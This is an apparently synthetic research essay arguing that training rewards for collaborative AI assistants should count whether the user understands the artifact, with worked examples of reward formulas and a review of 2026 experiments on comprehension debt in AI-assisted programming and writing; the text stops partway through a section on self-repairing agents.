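# User comprehension as part of the success reward for collaborative AI assistants

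## How collaborative conversations are scored in training, and what the score leaves out

A collaborative AI assistant is a language model that works with a person over several messages to produce an artifact the person needs, such as a program, a document or an analysis. Developers train the assistant by having it hold thousands of practice conversations, scoring each one, and adjusting the model to make high-scoring behaviour more likely. Much of the score usually depends on the artifact, such as whether a program passes its tests or how closely a document resembles a reference text. The score does not include whether the person could afterwards explain, check or change the program. In several experiments from 2026, people who let an assistant write their code understood it less well. This raises the question of whether a conversation should count as a success if the program passes its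 tests but the person does not know how it works.

### The training loop

Because human users are slow and expensive to involve, researchers have the assistant practice with a user simulator, a second language model that writes the user's messages. Suh, Raj and colleagues (2026) describe a typical setup in *Quantifying the Utility of User Simulators for Building Collaborative LLM Assistants*. The simulator is given a goal, such as getting a more concise version of a text, and opens the conversation. The assistant, which hasn't seen the goal, answers, and the two continue until the simulator signals that it has finished or they reach five exchanges. One complete conversation is called a rollout. Two more language models, acting as judges, then receive the transcript and the goal, and each grades the assistant's responses from 0 to 10. The average of the two grades is the terminal reward, a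 single number for the whole conversation.

On its own that number says little, because some tasks are easier than others. A widely used method called Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) deals with this by running the same task several times and comparing the results. Zeng, Das and colleagues (2026), in *Collaborative Theory of Mind*, run each task four times. If conversation *i* earns reward *R<sub>i</sub>*, its group-relative advantage is

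$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{R_i - \bar{R}}{\sigma_R + \epsilon}$$

where R̄ is the group's mean reward, σ<sub>R</sub> is its standard deviation, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A positive advantage makes what the assistant wrote in that conversation more likely in future, and a negative one makes it less likely. The advantage belongs to the conversation as a whole, so a lucid explanation in the second message and a pointless question in the third get the same credit. When every conversation in a group earns the same reward, every advantage is zero, and the rewards give the model no reason to prefer one conversation to another.

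*MIMESIS* (2026) applies GRPO to groups of complete conversations with a fixed simulator. *Training User Simulators with Latent Intrinsic Feedback* (2026) also uses GRPO, but its reward is the average of turn-by-turn ratings. Projects differ most in what the reward measures.

### Two rewards, term by term

Wu, Galley and colleagues (2025), in *COLLABLLM*, introduced a training framework of the same name for writing, coding and mathematics. Its reward for a conversation *t* with goal *g* has three terms:

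$$R^*(t \mid g) \simeq S(\text{Extract}(t),\, y_g) \;-\; \min[\lambda \cdot \text{TokenCount}(t),\, 1] \;+\; R_{\text{LLM}}(t)$$

The first term, task success, compares the final artifact extracted from the conversation with a reference *y<sub>g</sub>*. The measure is the share of programs that pass, the accuracy of a mathematical answer, or the overlap between a document and the article it should resemble. The second term is a penalty of λ for each token, meaning each word or word-piece that the user has to read or write. For coding, λ is 0.0005, so 1,000 tokens subtract half a point, and the penalty stops growing at 2,000 tokens. The third term is an interactivity score between 0 and 1 from a language model judge.

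Wu and colleagues score a single message by simulating a few possible continuations of the conversation and averaging the reward over them. They then train on these scores with two other reinforcement methods, PPO and DPO, rather than GRPO. The reward is still calculated for a conversation and has the same components.

Of the three terms, interactivity comes closest to measuring the user's understanding. The judge's instructions reserve the top grade for an assistant that asks all the relevant questions and "significantly enhances understanding and problem-solving". But the judge grades the assistant from the transcript, so an assistant can earn the top grade with an explanation that the user skipped. In the human evaluation, 201 participants wrote documents with an assistant, then rated the document and the interaction, while the researchers timed them. Satisfaction rose and time fell, but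 neither figure measures what the participants understood about the text they had produced.

Zeng and colleagues train an assistant to draft a response, predict how the user would reply, and revise the draft before showing it. Their reward has two parts, task performance and effort. With the weights they chose, it reads

$$R = R_{\text{task}} - 0.01\,C, \qquad C = 0.5\,\frac{n}{N} + 0.1\min\!\left(1, \frac{\ell_u}{B_u}\right) + 0.4\min\!\left(1, \frac{\ell_a}{B_a}\right)$$

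For coding, *R*<sub>task</sub> is the fraction of unit tests that the submitted program passes. For mathematics, it is 1 if the assistant shows the correct answer and 0 otherwise, and for writing, it is overlap with a reference article. The effort cost *C* measures the number of user messages *n* relative to the maximum *N*, and the tokens written by the user (*ℓ<sub>u</sub>*) and the assistant (*ℓ<sub>a</sub>*) relative to fixed budgets. The method's user model predicts what the user will say next, but an assistant can correctly predict "ok, thanks" without tracking whether the user understood.

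### Two users, one reward

Suppose a shop owner wants a script that merges two customer lists and keeps each customer's latest address. The assistant's script sorts all records by date, keeps the last one for each customer, and passes every test.

Suppose two owners have this conversation, and their transcripts are identical. The first has read the script and can explain that it works because the sort guarantees that the last record is also the most recent. The second ran the script and only glanced at the output. If a colleague later deletes the sort to save time, the first owner will know what has gone wrong, but the second will post parcels to old addresses.

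Both rewards score these two conversations the same. The program is the same, so task success is the same. The messages are also the same, so the length and effort terms are equal, and a judge reading identical transcripts has no grounds for giving different interactivity grades. Suppose the second reward is applied to a group of four, made up of these two conversations and two others that took equal effort but passed only half the tests. Without the effort term, which is equal for all four, the rewards are 1, 1, 0.5 and 0.5. The mean is 0.75 and the standard deviation is about 0.29. The advantages are therefore +0.87 for each of the owners' conversations and −0.87 for each of the others, so training reinforces both successes equally.

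Each reward is computed from the transcript, the artifact and some hidden reference material. None of these shows the difference between the two owners, so a better judge could not detect it. The missing evidence has to come from the owners themselves. A comprehension probe, meaning a few questions or a short task at the end of the conversation, would supply it, and a designer could add the result to the reward in several ways.

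Besides leaving understanding out, the reward can work against it. For example, four conversations might all produce the passing script under the coding settings of Zeng and colleagues, where *N* is 6 and the assistant's token budget is 600. Three are identical, but in the fourth the assistant uses one extra turn and 150 tokens to explain why the sort comes first. If the totals stay within budget, this lowers that conversation's reward by only about 0.0018. But because all four passed, this is the only difference in reward within the group, and dividing by the standard deviation magnifies it. The three conversations without the explanation each get an advantage of +0.5, and the one with it gets −1.5.

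This calculation uses the published formula and applies only when task scores tie. An explanation that leads the user to notice a mistake may raise the task score by many times the effort penalty it adds. The effort weight is small, but when Zeng and colleagues removed it, their trained assistants showed users between 15% and 61% more text, depending on the domain. Zeng and colleagues do not report how much of that text was explanation.

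CollabLLM's length penalty also discourages explanation, and does so more explicitly. At the rate used for coding tasks, a 200-token explanation lowers the score by 0.1 unless a better artifact or a higher interactivity grade offsets the loss.

### Three abilities

Rewarding comprehension requires a precise definition. Here it means three abilities with respect to a particular artifact: the user can *explain* in their own words what it does and why, *verify* whether it is right, and *maintain* it by repairing or extending it later without an assistant doing the work for them. *Judgment-Centred Software Engineering Education* (2026), a review of teaching with AI tools, lists similar abilities: explain, test, modify and justify.

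It would be convenient if the three always came together, since one test would then do for all. They do not.

A user can check an AI's work without being able to explain it. A developer interviewed for *How Do Practitioners Build SE Agents?* (2026) said that when a bug turns up in code people cannot understand, they have the AI fix it and then run regression tests, which check that behaviour that used to work still does. The tests give them some grounds for accepting the repair, but they cannot explain it. Zeng and colleagues build a similar user into training. Their simulated mathematics user has the reference answer and can reject a wrong solution, but is told that it does not know how to solve the problem.

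It is harder to tell whether users can maintain code they can't explain. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (Balepur, Baumler and colleagues, 2026), 54 computer science students built a small web game, some with an agent that edited their code and some with a chatbot that offered only generic snippets. The agent users did much worse on questions about their own code, but no worse than the others when everyone had to extend their game without the agent. They could often make the change without being able to answer the questions, partly because they started from a more complete game. Once the analysis accounted for that head start, the agent users did worse on the extension too.

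*Mitigating "Epistemic Debt" in Generative AI-Scaffolded Novice Programming using Metacognitive Scripts* (Sankaranarayanan, 2026) reports the opposite case. One group of 26 novices could insert a block of AI-written code in their program only after a language model had accepted their explanation of it. All 26 finished the program. The experimenter then broke it and took the AI away, and 10 of them failed to repair it within half an hour, even though their explanations had been accepted. The novices could retry a rejected explanation after getting hints, so a pass may overstate what they could have explained unaided.

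The definition of a comprehension score therefore has to specify which ability the score measures. The same distinctions make sense outside programming. The reader of a sales analysis might be able to explain why it leaves out one region, check a total against the accounts, or redo the analysis with next quarter's figures. All three cases above concern code or mathematics, so other evidence is needed to show whether these abilities separate in the same way for analyses and documents.

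Balepur and colleagues distinguish tests of learning, which measure whether people have acquired a skill they can use elsewhere, from tests of understanding, which measure whether they can reason about and work with their own code. The shop owner may fully understand the merging script and still be unable to write another, while a professional programmer may know the language well but have no idea what the assistant put in yesterday's module. Oertel, Klünder and Hebig (2026) note in *The Comprehension Gap in LLM-Assisted Software Development* that studies of AI assistance have mostly tested people on software libraries or existing codebases. They also checked a survey of 95 experiments on code comprehension and found none that tested participants on their own code. A reward for comprehension of the artifact requires less of the user than a reward for learning would, and evidence about one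 does not necessarily apply to the other.

### Comprehension debt

Software engineers call this loss of understanding "comprehension debt", a term that grew out of a metaphor about code. In *Papers, Talks and Position Statements*, an annotated list of his own work, Ward Cunningham traces the debt metaphor to his 1992 report on a portfolio management system called WyCash. *Managing Technical Debt*, an article in *Communications of the ACM*, quotes the original line: "Shipping first-time code is like going into debt." A team that ships quickly saves time now but loses it later, when the untidy code slows every change. Comprehension debt applies the metaphor to people instead of code. It is the gap between what people understand of a system and what they need to understand to work on it. Ahmad (2026), in *Comprehension Debt in GenAI-Assisted Software Engineering Projects*, credits the term to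 Jason Gorman and observes that the gap can widen even when the code is good and the tests pass.

Storey (2026), in *From Technical Debt to Cognitive and Intent Debt*, uses "cognitive debt" to mean the erosion of a team's shared understanding over time. By the eighth week of a course, one of Storey's student teams could no longer make simple changes. The students blamed messy code, but the deeper problem was that nobody could explain why they had made certain design decisions. Storey recommends treating understanding as a deliverable, alongside working code. Osmani (2026), in *Comprehension Debt*, uses both "cognitive debt" and "comprehension debt" for the growing gap between how much code exists and how much of it any person understands.

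These definitions differ. Osmani's gap widens with every unread line, including lines that nobody will ever need to work on. Ahmad measures the shortfall against what the work requires, which is more sensible because, as Storey points out, no one person has to understand a whole system. *Cognitive Debt in the GenAI Era* (2026) uses "comprehension debt" for individuals and "cognitive debt" for groups. For a conversation with one user, the most useful definition is the narrowest, from Oertel and colleagues, who define individual cognitive debt as one person's insufficient comprehension of a system for a specific task. By that definition, the second shop owner has no cognitive debt while the script runs without changes, but has a good deal once it needs repair.

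## Experiments in which the artifact passes and the user does not understand it

Two experiments from 2026 show how close real people come to the position of the second shop owner, an invented character who has a working script and no idea why it works. In both, researchers had people produce a program with varying amounts of AI help, then tested them on that same program. Other experiments tested people on code someone else had written, or on a skill the work might have taught them. The loss of comprehension is clearest when people are tested on their own code, and much less clear in existing codebases.

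### Recognising and explaining one's own program

For the web-game experiment mentioned earlier, Balepur and colleagues recruited 59 computer science students from two American colleges and kept the data of the 54 who passed their attention checks. They randomly assigned half of these students to an agent and half to a chatbot, both running on OpenAI's GPT-4.1. The agent could read and edit the student's files. It proposed changes for the student to accept or reject and summarised what it had done. The chatbot could not see the files and gave code snippets of at most five lines, so its users had to write the program themselves. The experiment therefore compares two amounts of AI help, with no group working without AI.

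The students had 50 minutes to build the game, a variant of tic-tac-toe called zic-zac-zoe. It has a five-by-five board, each player places two symbols per turn, and a complete row or column wins but a diagonal does not. The page had to show whose turn it was and announce the result. An LLM judge checked each game against 15 rules that the students never saw. Agent users finished sooner and their games met more of the rules, so a reward based on the artifact would have been higher for their conversations.

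The researchers then hid the code and asked each student 12 questions about it. They had not warned the students that questions would follow. There were three questions of each of four types, and these are the average scores:

| Question about the student's own program | Agent users | Chatbot users | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names and elements does it contain? | 70% | 79% | −9 points |
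| Which of these two equivalent snippets is in it? | 59% | 96% | −37 points |
| What is this snippet for? | 63% | 86% | −23 points |
| What would happen if this snippet changed? | 74% | 75% | −1 point |

The second row has the widest gap. Guessing between two options gives 50%, so agent users did only slightly better than chance at recognising their own program. But this mostly tests memory, because the two snippets do the same job and a student could forget which one the game uses while still knowing how the game decides who has won.

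The third row is more worrying because it comes closer to testing the ability to explain. Each question shows the snippet, so the student doesn't have to remember it, only work out what it does in the game. Agent users still got more than a third of these questions wrong, compared with about one in seven for chatbot users.

The last row is a contrary result from the same experiment. One of these questions asks what would happen if somebody renamed the page element that displays the game's status while the script went on looking for the old name. (The status would never update.) Agent users did as well as chatbot users on such questions, with a p-value of 0.92, meaning that chance alone would very often produce a difference at least this large. Balepur and colleagues offer two explanations. The questions may have been too easy, or people who work with an agent may still learn how the website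 behaves without learning how the code does it. If the second explanation is right, then "understanding the program" includes at least understanding its behavior and understanding its code, and agents damage only the latter.

The gap also varied by file. It was widest on questions about the JavaScript, which holds the game's logic, including the code that decides who wins. Agent users scored 64% on those questions and chatbot users 95%. The scores were 69% and 90% for the page's structure, and 63% and 76% for its styling. The difference for styling falls just short of the usual threshold for statistical significance.

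### Why a good program reveals little about its user

Balepur and colleagues tested whether artifact quality tracks comprehension closely enough to stand in for it in a reward. They first used a regression to predict each student's comprehension score from the assistant the student had used and the student's score on a web programming quiz taken before the task. The model allowed the effect of the quiz score to differ between the two groups. It accounted for about 40% of the variation in comprehension (adjusted R² of 0.40, which corrects for the number of predictors). Adding the quality of the student's game raised the adjusted R² to 0.42.

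Once a researcher knows which assistant students used and how much they knew beforehand, the quality of their games adds almost nothing to the prediction of their understanding. This may be partly because nearly all the agent users produced good games, which leaves little variation in quality. That would still be a problem for the designer of a reward, because when a capable assistant makes most artifacts good, checking the artifact no longer distinguishes between users.

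Students who scored higher on the background quiz about web programming built better games if they used the chatbot, but not if they used the agent, because novices with the agent submitted code about as accurate as the experts' code. The novices understood the code less well, however. Teachers and employers have long treated a working program as evidence that its author knows how to program, but in this experiment it was much weaker evidence when the student had used the agent.

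### Extending the program without the agent

After the questions, the students had 20 minutes to extend their own game. Only 16% said they had expected to have to change their code later. They had to let a player win by occupying all four corners, colour one player's symbols red and the other's blue, and add a reset button. Everyone now used the chatbot, and those who had used the agent before got a five-minute warm-up. An LLM judge scored the extended games against 12 new rules.

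As already mentioned, agent users matched chatbot users here partly because of their head start. To estimate how far this offset their weaker comprehension, Balepur and colleagues used a path model, which splits the effect of one variable on another into the routes by which it might travel. Having used the agent might affect the extension score by giving the student a better game to start from, by changing how well the student understood the game, or in some other way. The estimates are:

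$$\underbrace{0.038}_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{0.177}_{\text{better starting code}} \; \underbrace{-\,0.204}_{\text{lower comprehension}} \; \underbrace{+\,0.065}_{\text{everything else}}$$

Each of the first two terms on the right is a product. The starting-code term is the amount by which agent users' games were better, multiplied by the increase in extension score associated with each unit of improvement in the starting game. The comprehension term is calculated the same way. Both are expressed as shares of the 12 rules, so the better starting code accounts for a gain of about two rules, and the lower comprehension for a loss of slightly more than two. The remainder, 0.065, is too small to distinguish from zero.

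The total is uncertain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from −0.163 to 0.239, so the data are compatible with agent users doing noticeably worse or noticeably better on the extension. The estimates for the two opposing routes are more certain, and neither interval includes zero.

A more basic problem, which a larger sample would not fix, is that the researchers assigned students to an assistant at random but couldn't assign comprehension at random. Students who concentrated harder might have scored better on both the questions and the extension, and this would appear in the model as an effect of comprehension. Balepur and colleagues reduce the problem by including the background quiz, but a quiz on web programming doesn't measure effort. The model's fit to the data can't resolve this either, because a model with this many connections fits any data perfectly. Cancelling effects are a plausible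 explanation of the results, but an experiment that raised comprehension without changing the code would test that explanation better.

Even so, the model shows that using an extension task to measure comprehension is problematic, because the score also depends on the starting code. When Balepur and colleagues added the quality of the starting game and the comprehension score to their prediction of extension scores, the adjusted R² rose from 0.05 to 0.34 according to the paper's text, or to 0.22 according to a figure caption. Either way, both factors mattered. An assistant that wrote tidier code could therefore raise its users' extension scores without teaching them anything.

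### Ten minutes saved and half a minute lost

In the zic-zac-zoe experiment, the two groups produced programs of different quality, which complicates every later comparison. Oertel and colleagues avoided this by requiring every program to pass. They also used a crossover design, in which each participant works under every condition, so they could compare each person's results across conditions. Their 35 participants included students, academic staff and professional developers.

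Each participant saw three small Java tasks: removing the final line break from a text, converting percentages to grades, and calculating invoices. They solved one by hand, solved another with an LLM chat, and only read the description of the third. The researchers varied which task went with which condition. They ran each submitted solution against a set of tests, and if it failed, they gave the participant a hint and asked them to try again. By the end, the hand-written and AI-assisted programs had passed the same kind of check, as the two shop owners' scripts did.

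The researchers had told participants that the experiment was about code quality and efficiency, so that they would not study their code unusually closely. They then planted four faults in each participant's two programs, and five in a ready-made solution to the task that the participant had not solved. A fault might be a plus sign changed to a minus, a reversed condition, or a count that was off by one. Participants had to find the faults by reading, which tests whether they can *verify* the program, in this report's terms.

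| | Self-written | LLM-assisted | Unseen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 88.5% | 80% | 66.9% |
| Seconds per fault found (model estimate) | 32.5 | 41.6 | 87.2 |
| Average time spent searching | 2 min 3 s | 2 min 33 s | 4 min 8 s |
| Share of markings that were wrong | 2.4% | 3.4% | 12.7% |

People were best at finding faults in code they had written themselves, but they did far better on AI-assisted code than on code they had never seen. Prompting for a solution, checking it and fitting it into the project evidently taught them something about the code.

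Participants took an estimated 22% less time to find each fault in their own code than in AI-assisted code. The difference is barely statistically significant, with a confidence interval from about 1% to about 38%. The raw averages are further apart, at 37 seconds for their own code and 60 for AI-assisted code, partly because a few very slow searches raise them. The statistical model's estimates are the better guide because it reduces the influence of those searches and adjusts for differences such as programming proficiency.

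Participants took an average of 24 minutes 41 seconds to write a program by hand and 14 minutes 31 seconds with the LLM. Using the LLM saved them about ten minutes of writing but added about 30 seconds to the later search. Counting only time, someone would have to do about twenty such searches before writing the code by hand became faster overall.

The comparison of times leaves out another drawback of AI assistance, the faults that participants never found. They missed 11.5% of the faults in their own code and 20% of those in AI-assisted code. With four faults in each program, this comes to roughly one extra missed fault for every three people. Whether that matters depends on the program. A missed fault in an invoice calculator could cost a business far more than ten minutes of a programmer's time, while one in a script that someone runs once and deletes may do no harm. Designers therefore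 can't conclude from this experiment whether the trade is worth making in general.

It is also unclear how much of the advantage came from understanding. Participants said they had found 59% of the faults in their own code by remembering what the original looked like, against 34% in AI-assisted code. A person who remembers typing a plus sign will notice a minus without thinking about the calculation. Oertel and colleagues acknowledge this, and reply that both memory and comprehension contribute to cognitive debt. That reply is reasonable for someone who has to repair the code the same afternoon, but less reassuring for someone who returns to it a year later and may have forgotten the details of both programs.

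The two experiments on people's own code agree on the direction of the effect, but its size seems different in each. Agent users could barely recognise their own game, while users of the LLM chat found four in five faults. The different tests may fully explain this, but the work also differed. Oertel and colleagues' participants wrote a single method, had to transfer code from a chat window, and used a model that often needed correcting. Balepur and colleagues' agent edited three files directly, and its users ended up with JavaScript files averaging 125 lines, compared with 83 for chatbot users, so they had more code to understand and less need to handle it.

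### Changing code that somebody else wrote

Much professional programming is changing large systems that other people built. In this work, the user may contribute a few dozen lines, and comprehension usually means knowing how the surrounding system works.

Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) had 15 graduate students add features to a sports analytics website with about 3,800 lines of code. The students had 30 minutes to add one feature without GitHub Copilot, an AI assistant built into the code editor, and then 30 minutes to add a similar one with it. After each session, they answered eight questions about the codebase, such as which files they would have to change to add an error message, or how the site would behave if somebody removed a certain block of code.

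With Copilot, the average number of tests passed rose from 4.2 to 7.2 out of 13. The average comprehension score fell from 7.86 to 7.27 out of 15, a difference that could easily be due to chance (p = 0.59). Eight students had lower comprehension scores with Copilot and seven had higher ones. One student passed all 13 tests by pasting in Copilot's first answer, and scored 5 on the comprehension questions.

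The students always used Copilot second, after half an hour in the codebase, so practice may explain part of the improvement in tests passed. Practice should also have raised their comprehension scores, but the scores did not rise. Familiarity may have improved comprehension while Copilot reduced it by about as much, but there is no way to tell with 15 people and a fixed order.

The questions about removing code resemble Balepur and colleagues' questions about changing a snippet, and again there was no reliable difference. Participants averaged 57% without Copilot and 50% with it. This is only weak support for the idea that AI help does little damage to people's sense of how a change would affect a program, because a sample of 15 could easily miss a moderate effect.

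*Grasping AI Reliance in Program Comprehension and Coding* (Alakmeh et al., 2026), a second study of existing code, compared developers working with and without AI on an unfamiliar web application. Oertel and colleagues report that its 21 participants also showed no major differences in comprehension between the two conditions. Qiao and colleagues add that the conditions did differ in how well people completed the tasks. Results varied among developers, however. Those who let the AI steer their work performed well only while they had it, and struggled to answer comprehension questions or apply what they had learned to another task.

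These null results are compatible with the findings about people's own code. In an existing codebase, neither group has written most of the code the questions cover, so people who delegate miss less of the understanding that comes from writing it themselves. That would explain the smaller gap, but nobody has tested this by giving the same people both kinds of task with the same questions. So far, the evidence that AI help reduces comprehension is stronger for new programs than for changes to existing ones, and a comprehension reward designed for new programs might do little when people change existing code.

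### Learning a skill along the way

The most widely discussed experiment in this area, Shen and Tamkin's *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), tested whether programmers learn a new tool less well when an AI helps them use it. The 52 participants used Python every week but had never used Trio, a Python library for running several operations at once. They had up to 35 minutes to write a timer that keeps printing while other functions run, and a function that retrieves records and handles missing ones. Half the participants had a chat assistant based on GPT-4o, which could see their code and would write the whole solution if asked. Everyone then took a quiz without AI.

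The AI group scored 4.15 points lower on a 27-point quiz, a gap of about 15% of the available marks. This is a sizeable effect, at 0.74 standard deviations (p = 0.01). The paper gives the gap as 17%, which does not match its own point totals. Anthropic, the AI company whose fellowship programme supported the research, gives averages of 50% and 67% in the text of its summary, but about 50% and 65% in the accompanying chart.

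Unlike the participants in the other experiments, these programmers gained little speed from using AI. The AI group was about two minutes faster on average, which could easily be chance. Some of them spent much of the session writing questions to the assistant, in one case for 11 minutes. But AI did help people finish, since everyone in the AI group completed the second task, while 4 of the 26 people in the other group ran out of time.

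The gap was widest on debugging questions, and Shen and Tamkin think this is because participants with AI ran into fewer errors. The typical participant with AI ran into one error during the tasks, compared with three for the typical participant without AI. Many of the extra errors came from misunderstanding Trio, so people had to learn how the library worked to get past them. Similarly, five of Oertel and colleagues' participants said they later knew where to look for planted faults because of mistakes they had made while programming. If errors do help people learn in this way, an assistant that prevents all of them also removes chances to learn, however good its explanations are. Neither study varied the number of errors independently, so the mechanism remains a hypothesis.

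Quiz scores within the AI group varied widely with how people used the assistant. Those who had it write everything averaged 39%, while two people who had it write the code and then asked it questions about that code averaged 86%. Shen and Tamkin sorted participants into these groups of two to seven people afterwards, so the differences may reflect who chose to work in each way. Still, the results suggest that using an AI assistant need not lead to a low score.

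The quiz tested learning, not comprehension of an artifact. One question was what happens in Trio to a parent task when one of its child tasks raises an unhandled error. A participant who didn't know the answer might still be able to explain the timer program they had just written.

Evidence on learning is also more divided than the Trio result alone suggests. In *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI* (2026), students who studied without AI improved their test scores by about one standard deviation in a single session. Access to AI increased that gain by about a quarter, and part of the benefit remained a week later. *Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* (2026), a survey of such trials, describes experiments with a combined 1,222 participants in which AI help improved immediate performance but worsened later performance without AI. The harm was concentrated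 among people who asked for solutions rather than hints. Some of the disagreement may arise because people who are studying have a different aim from people who want to finish a task quickly. Programmers in the Trio experiment knew a quiz was coming, but the researchers had also told them to work as fast as they could.

### Essays

The best-known evidence on artifacts other than code comes from an essay-writing experiment. In *Your Brain on ChatGPT*, Kosmyna, Hauptmann and colleagues (2025) divided 54 people into three groups that wrote with an LLM, a search engine, or no tools. According to The Decoder, most were students at Boston-area universities, and they had 20 minutes for each essay, on topics from a college admissions test. Each participant wrote three essays under the same condition over several months.

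When the researchers asked participants to quote from their own essays, 83% of the ChatGPT group could not, compared with 11% of each of the other two groups (Education Week, 2025). If the groups were equal in size, that is 15 of 18 people compared with 2 of 18. Of the study's results, this one bears most directly on comprehension. The ChatGPT group also felt the least ownership of their essays.

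The difference is striking even with so few people, but quoting is a narrow test. It is like asking programmers which of two equivalent snippets is theirs, the question agent users did worst on. Someone who cannot quote a sentence from their essay may still be able to state its argument, defend it against an objection, or notice that a paragraph contradicts it. Those abilities would correspond to explaining and verifying a program, and the inability to quote is only indirect evidence about them.

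Most of the publicity concerned a different measurement, brain activity recorded with electrodes on the scalp (EEG). Kosmyna and colleagues found the weakest connectivity between brain regions in the LLM group. In a fourth session, people who had been writing with the LLM wrote without it, and those who had been writing unaided used it. Only 18 of the 54 participants took part, so the results for each direction of the switch come from a small fraction of the original sample. In a published comment, Stanković, Hirche and colleagues (2026) criticise the study's sample size, its EEG methods, inconsistencies in the reported results and the difficulty of reproducing the analysis. Even if the brain measurements are sound, they concern how people worked while writing and cannot show whether an author understands the finished essay.

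*Toward Measuring AI's Effects on Skill Formation* describes another essay experiment, with 117 participants, in which ChatGPT improved essay scores but made no detectable difference to how much people learned about the subject or could apply elsewhere. This experiment also measured learning rather than comprehension of the essay itself. There is suggestive evidence that people remember less of the documents an LLM helped them write, but these experiments don't show whether they understand them less. None of the experiments described here provides evidence about data analyses.

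### Small samples, short tasks and older models

The two experiments that test people on their own code have 89 participants in total. Most of the others are no larger, and several of the samples are mostly students. Students may be less practised than professionals at reading other people's code, which could exaggerate the effect. But Shen and Tamkin's participants were mostly working programmers, and those without AI scored higher at every level of experience, although some of these subgroups were very small.

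The tasks were also short, and the tests came almost immediately. A zic-zac-zoe game takes less than an hour to build, and each of Oertel and colleagues' programs is a single Java method. Some of their participants saw little difference in comprehension at this size but expected a greater difference with larger programs. That is plausible, since nobody can hold a large program in mind after skimming it, but it is only a prediction. None of the code experiments had people return weeks later to repair what they had made, which is when comprehension debt is supposed to cause problems.

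The participants also had little reason to care whether they understood the code. The students building zic-zac-zoe received course credit for taking part and would never have to maintain the game. Someone who will be responsible for a program for years might read the agent's changes more carefully, but they might also have a deadline and read them less carefully. It is therefore hard to say whether they would understand their program better or worse than the students did.

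The models are also a limitation, because GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Qwen3-32B are all well behind the assistants of late 2026. Oertel and colleagues used Qwen3-32B and turned off its reasoning mode to save time. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents require less human participation. Oertel and colleagues say that better models could give users less reason to engage with the code, because it would need less correction, but could also write code closer to what users expect, which would make it easier to follow.

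When the researchers gave their model only the task description for a grade calculator, its first attempt was wrong in all ten trials. Participants assigned that task with the LLM therefore often had to find out what was wrong before their program would pass. A current model would probably write a correct program on the first attempt, and the participant could submit it without reading it.

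## When a user's understanding should count towards success

A participant who submits a correct program without reading it passes the artifact check. The experiments show that such participants often understand their program less well, but they don't show that the conversation failed as a result. Most people can't explain how their word processor saves a file and don't need to. Whether comprehension should count towards success therefore depends on what users may have to do with the artifact after the conversation ends.

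### What users may have to do later

Balepur and colleagues give three reasons why programmers should understand code that an agent wrote for them. They may have to work without AI, explain the code to somebody else, or prevent a catastrophic error such as deleting a database. A further reason, common in open-source projects, is that they may be held responsible for the code. These reasons call for different abilities.

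Someone who has to take over from the assistant must be able to *maintain* the artifact. The AI service may be down, an employer may forbid its use on confidential work, or the assistant may keep failing to fix a bug. Ginac (2026), in *Epistemological Debt*, describes an engineer who gives a model an error message, tries its patch, and repeats this with the next error, sometimes for dozens of rounds, without forming any idea of the cause. Ginac predicts that organisations that rely heavily on AI will take longer than comparable ones to diagnose unfamiliar failures, but not to notice them. The paper presents a conceptual framework, and Ginac has not tested the prediction.

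To notice a harmful error, a user must be able to *verify*. The shop owner with the merged customer lists has to know that a customer who moved in June should not have an address from March, but doesn't have to read code. This reason applies the most widely of the four, because an error can do harm the first time a program runs, before anyone has tried to change it.

A user who hands work on must be able to *explain* it, because a successor can read the code but may not be able to work out the reasons behind it. For *When Review Alone No Longer Scales*, Stolze and Strässle (2026) interviewed an engineering manager who could not change parts of a system because he could no longer trace why things were where they were.

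Users who are accountable for a result must be able to explain and verify it. A manager who presents a sales analysis to the board may have to say why it leaves out a region, and saying that the assistant left it out will not be an adequate answer. This reason for counting understanding applies to documents and analyses as much as to programs.

All this shows that understanding is useful. To justify including it in the reward, a designer also has to show that it is worth the user's time and that no easier method gives the same protection. Most objections are to one of these two claims.

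### Users ask for programs and prefer the agent

One objection to rewarding comprehension is that an assistant's job is usually to produce what the user asked for, and few users ask to understand it. The ratings that Balepur and colleagues collected support this objection. After building the game, students rated their agreement with a series of statements from 1 to 5. Chatbot users, who had written most of their code themselves, gave an average of 4.2 to the statement that they understood how it worked. But their average preference ratings for new tasks were 3.9 for the agent, 2.7 for the chatbot they had just used, and 1.9 for working with neither. Agent users also preferred the agent, although they recognised that they understood their code less well. One student questioned the point of learning it all "when the AI can build it out for you".

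These ratings are good evidence that people won't give up agents for the sake of understanding, but weaker evidence that they don't want to understand, because the alternative was a chatbot that didn't do the work for them. A comprehension term in the reward is meant to produce an agent that does the work and also leaves its user better informed, and nobody in the experiment tried such an agent. The students also gave these ratings before they had to extend their game, so they had not yet faced any consequences of not understanding it. Chatbot users gave their highest rating, 4.1, to being able to switch between the agent and the chatbot.

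Not all developers prefer agents. The RDEL newsletter article *How do coding agents compare to copilots for developer productivity?* summarises a study that compared an agent with GitHub Copilot. In the study, 70% of participants strongly agreed that the agent let them do work they could not have done with Copilot, but 60% said they would still prefer Copilot for everyday work. More than half disagreed that they understood the agent's output better, and some found its changes hard to control. Weaker understanding may partly explain their preference, though these figures cannot establish that.

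The evidence on preferences is therefore a strong argument against making every user sit through an explanation, but it does not show that users would object to understanding more if it took little time or effort.

### Disposable software

Researchers and practitioners widely agree that some code isn't worth the effort of understanding it. Balepur and colleagues concede that speed may be all that matters for a personal project built for fun. Alenezi (2026), in *Specification-Driven Development as the Foundation of AI-Native Enterprise Software Engineering*, generally argues for strict controls on AI-written code but accepts loosely reviewed code for prototypes and experiments. A software architect told Stolze and Strässle that a short-lived user interface prototype may not require any developer to understand its individual lines.

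Testing whether users can maintain an artifact makes no sense if they are about to throw it away, but they may still need to verify it. A manager might run a sales analysis once, close a shop because of the result, and delete the file. Somebody should have checked that analysis, even though nobody will maintain it. Designers should therefore consider how long an artifact's consequences will last, as well as how long the artifact will be kept.

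Users may also be wrong about what is disposable, since a prototype that works tends to stay in use. A designer can do little about this when the conversation ends, except avoid treating "it's only a prototype" as certain.

### Agents that repair their own code

The shop owner may never need to repair the script if the assistant that wrote it can do so. This objection has grown stronger, and will probably continue to, as assistants have gone beyond completing a line or answering in a chat window. They now plan a change, make it across many files, run the tests and revise their work.

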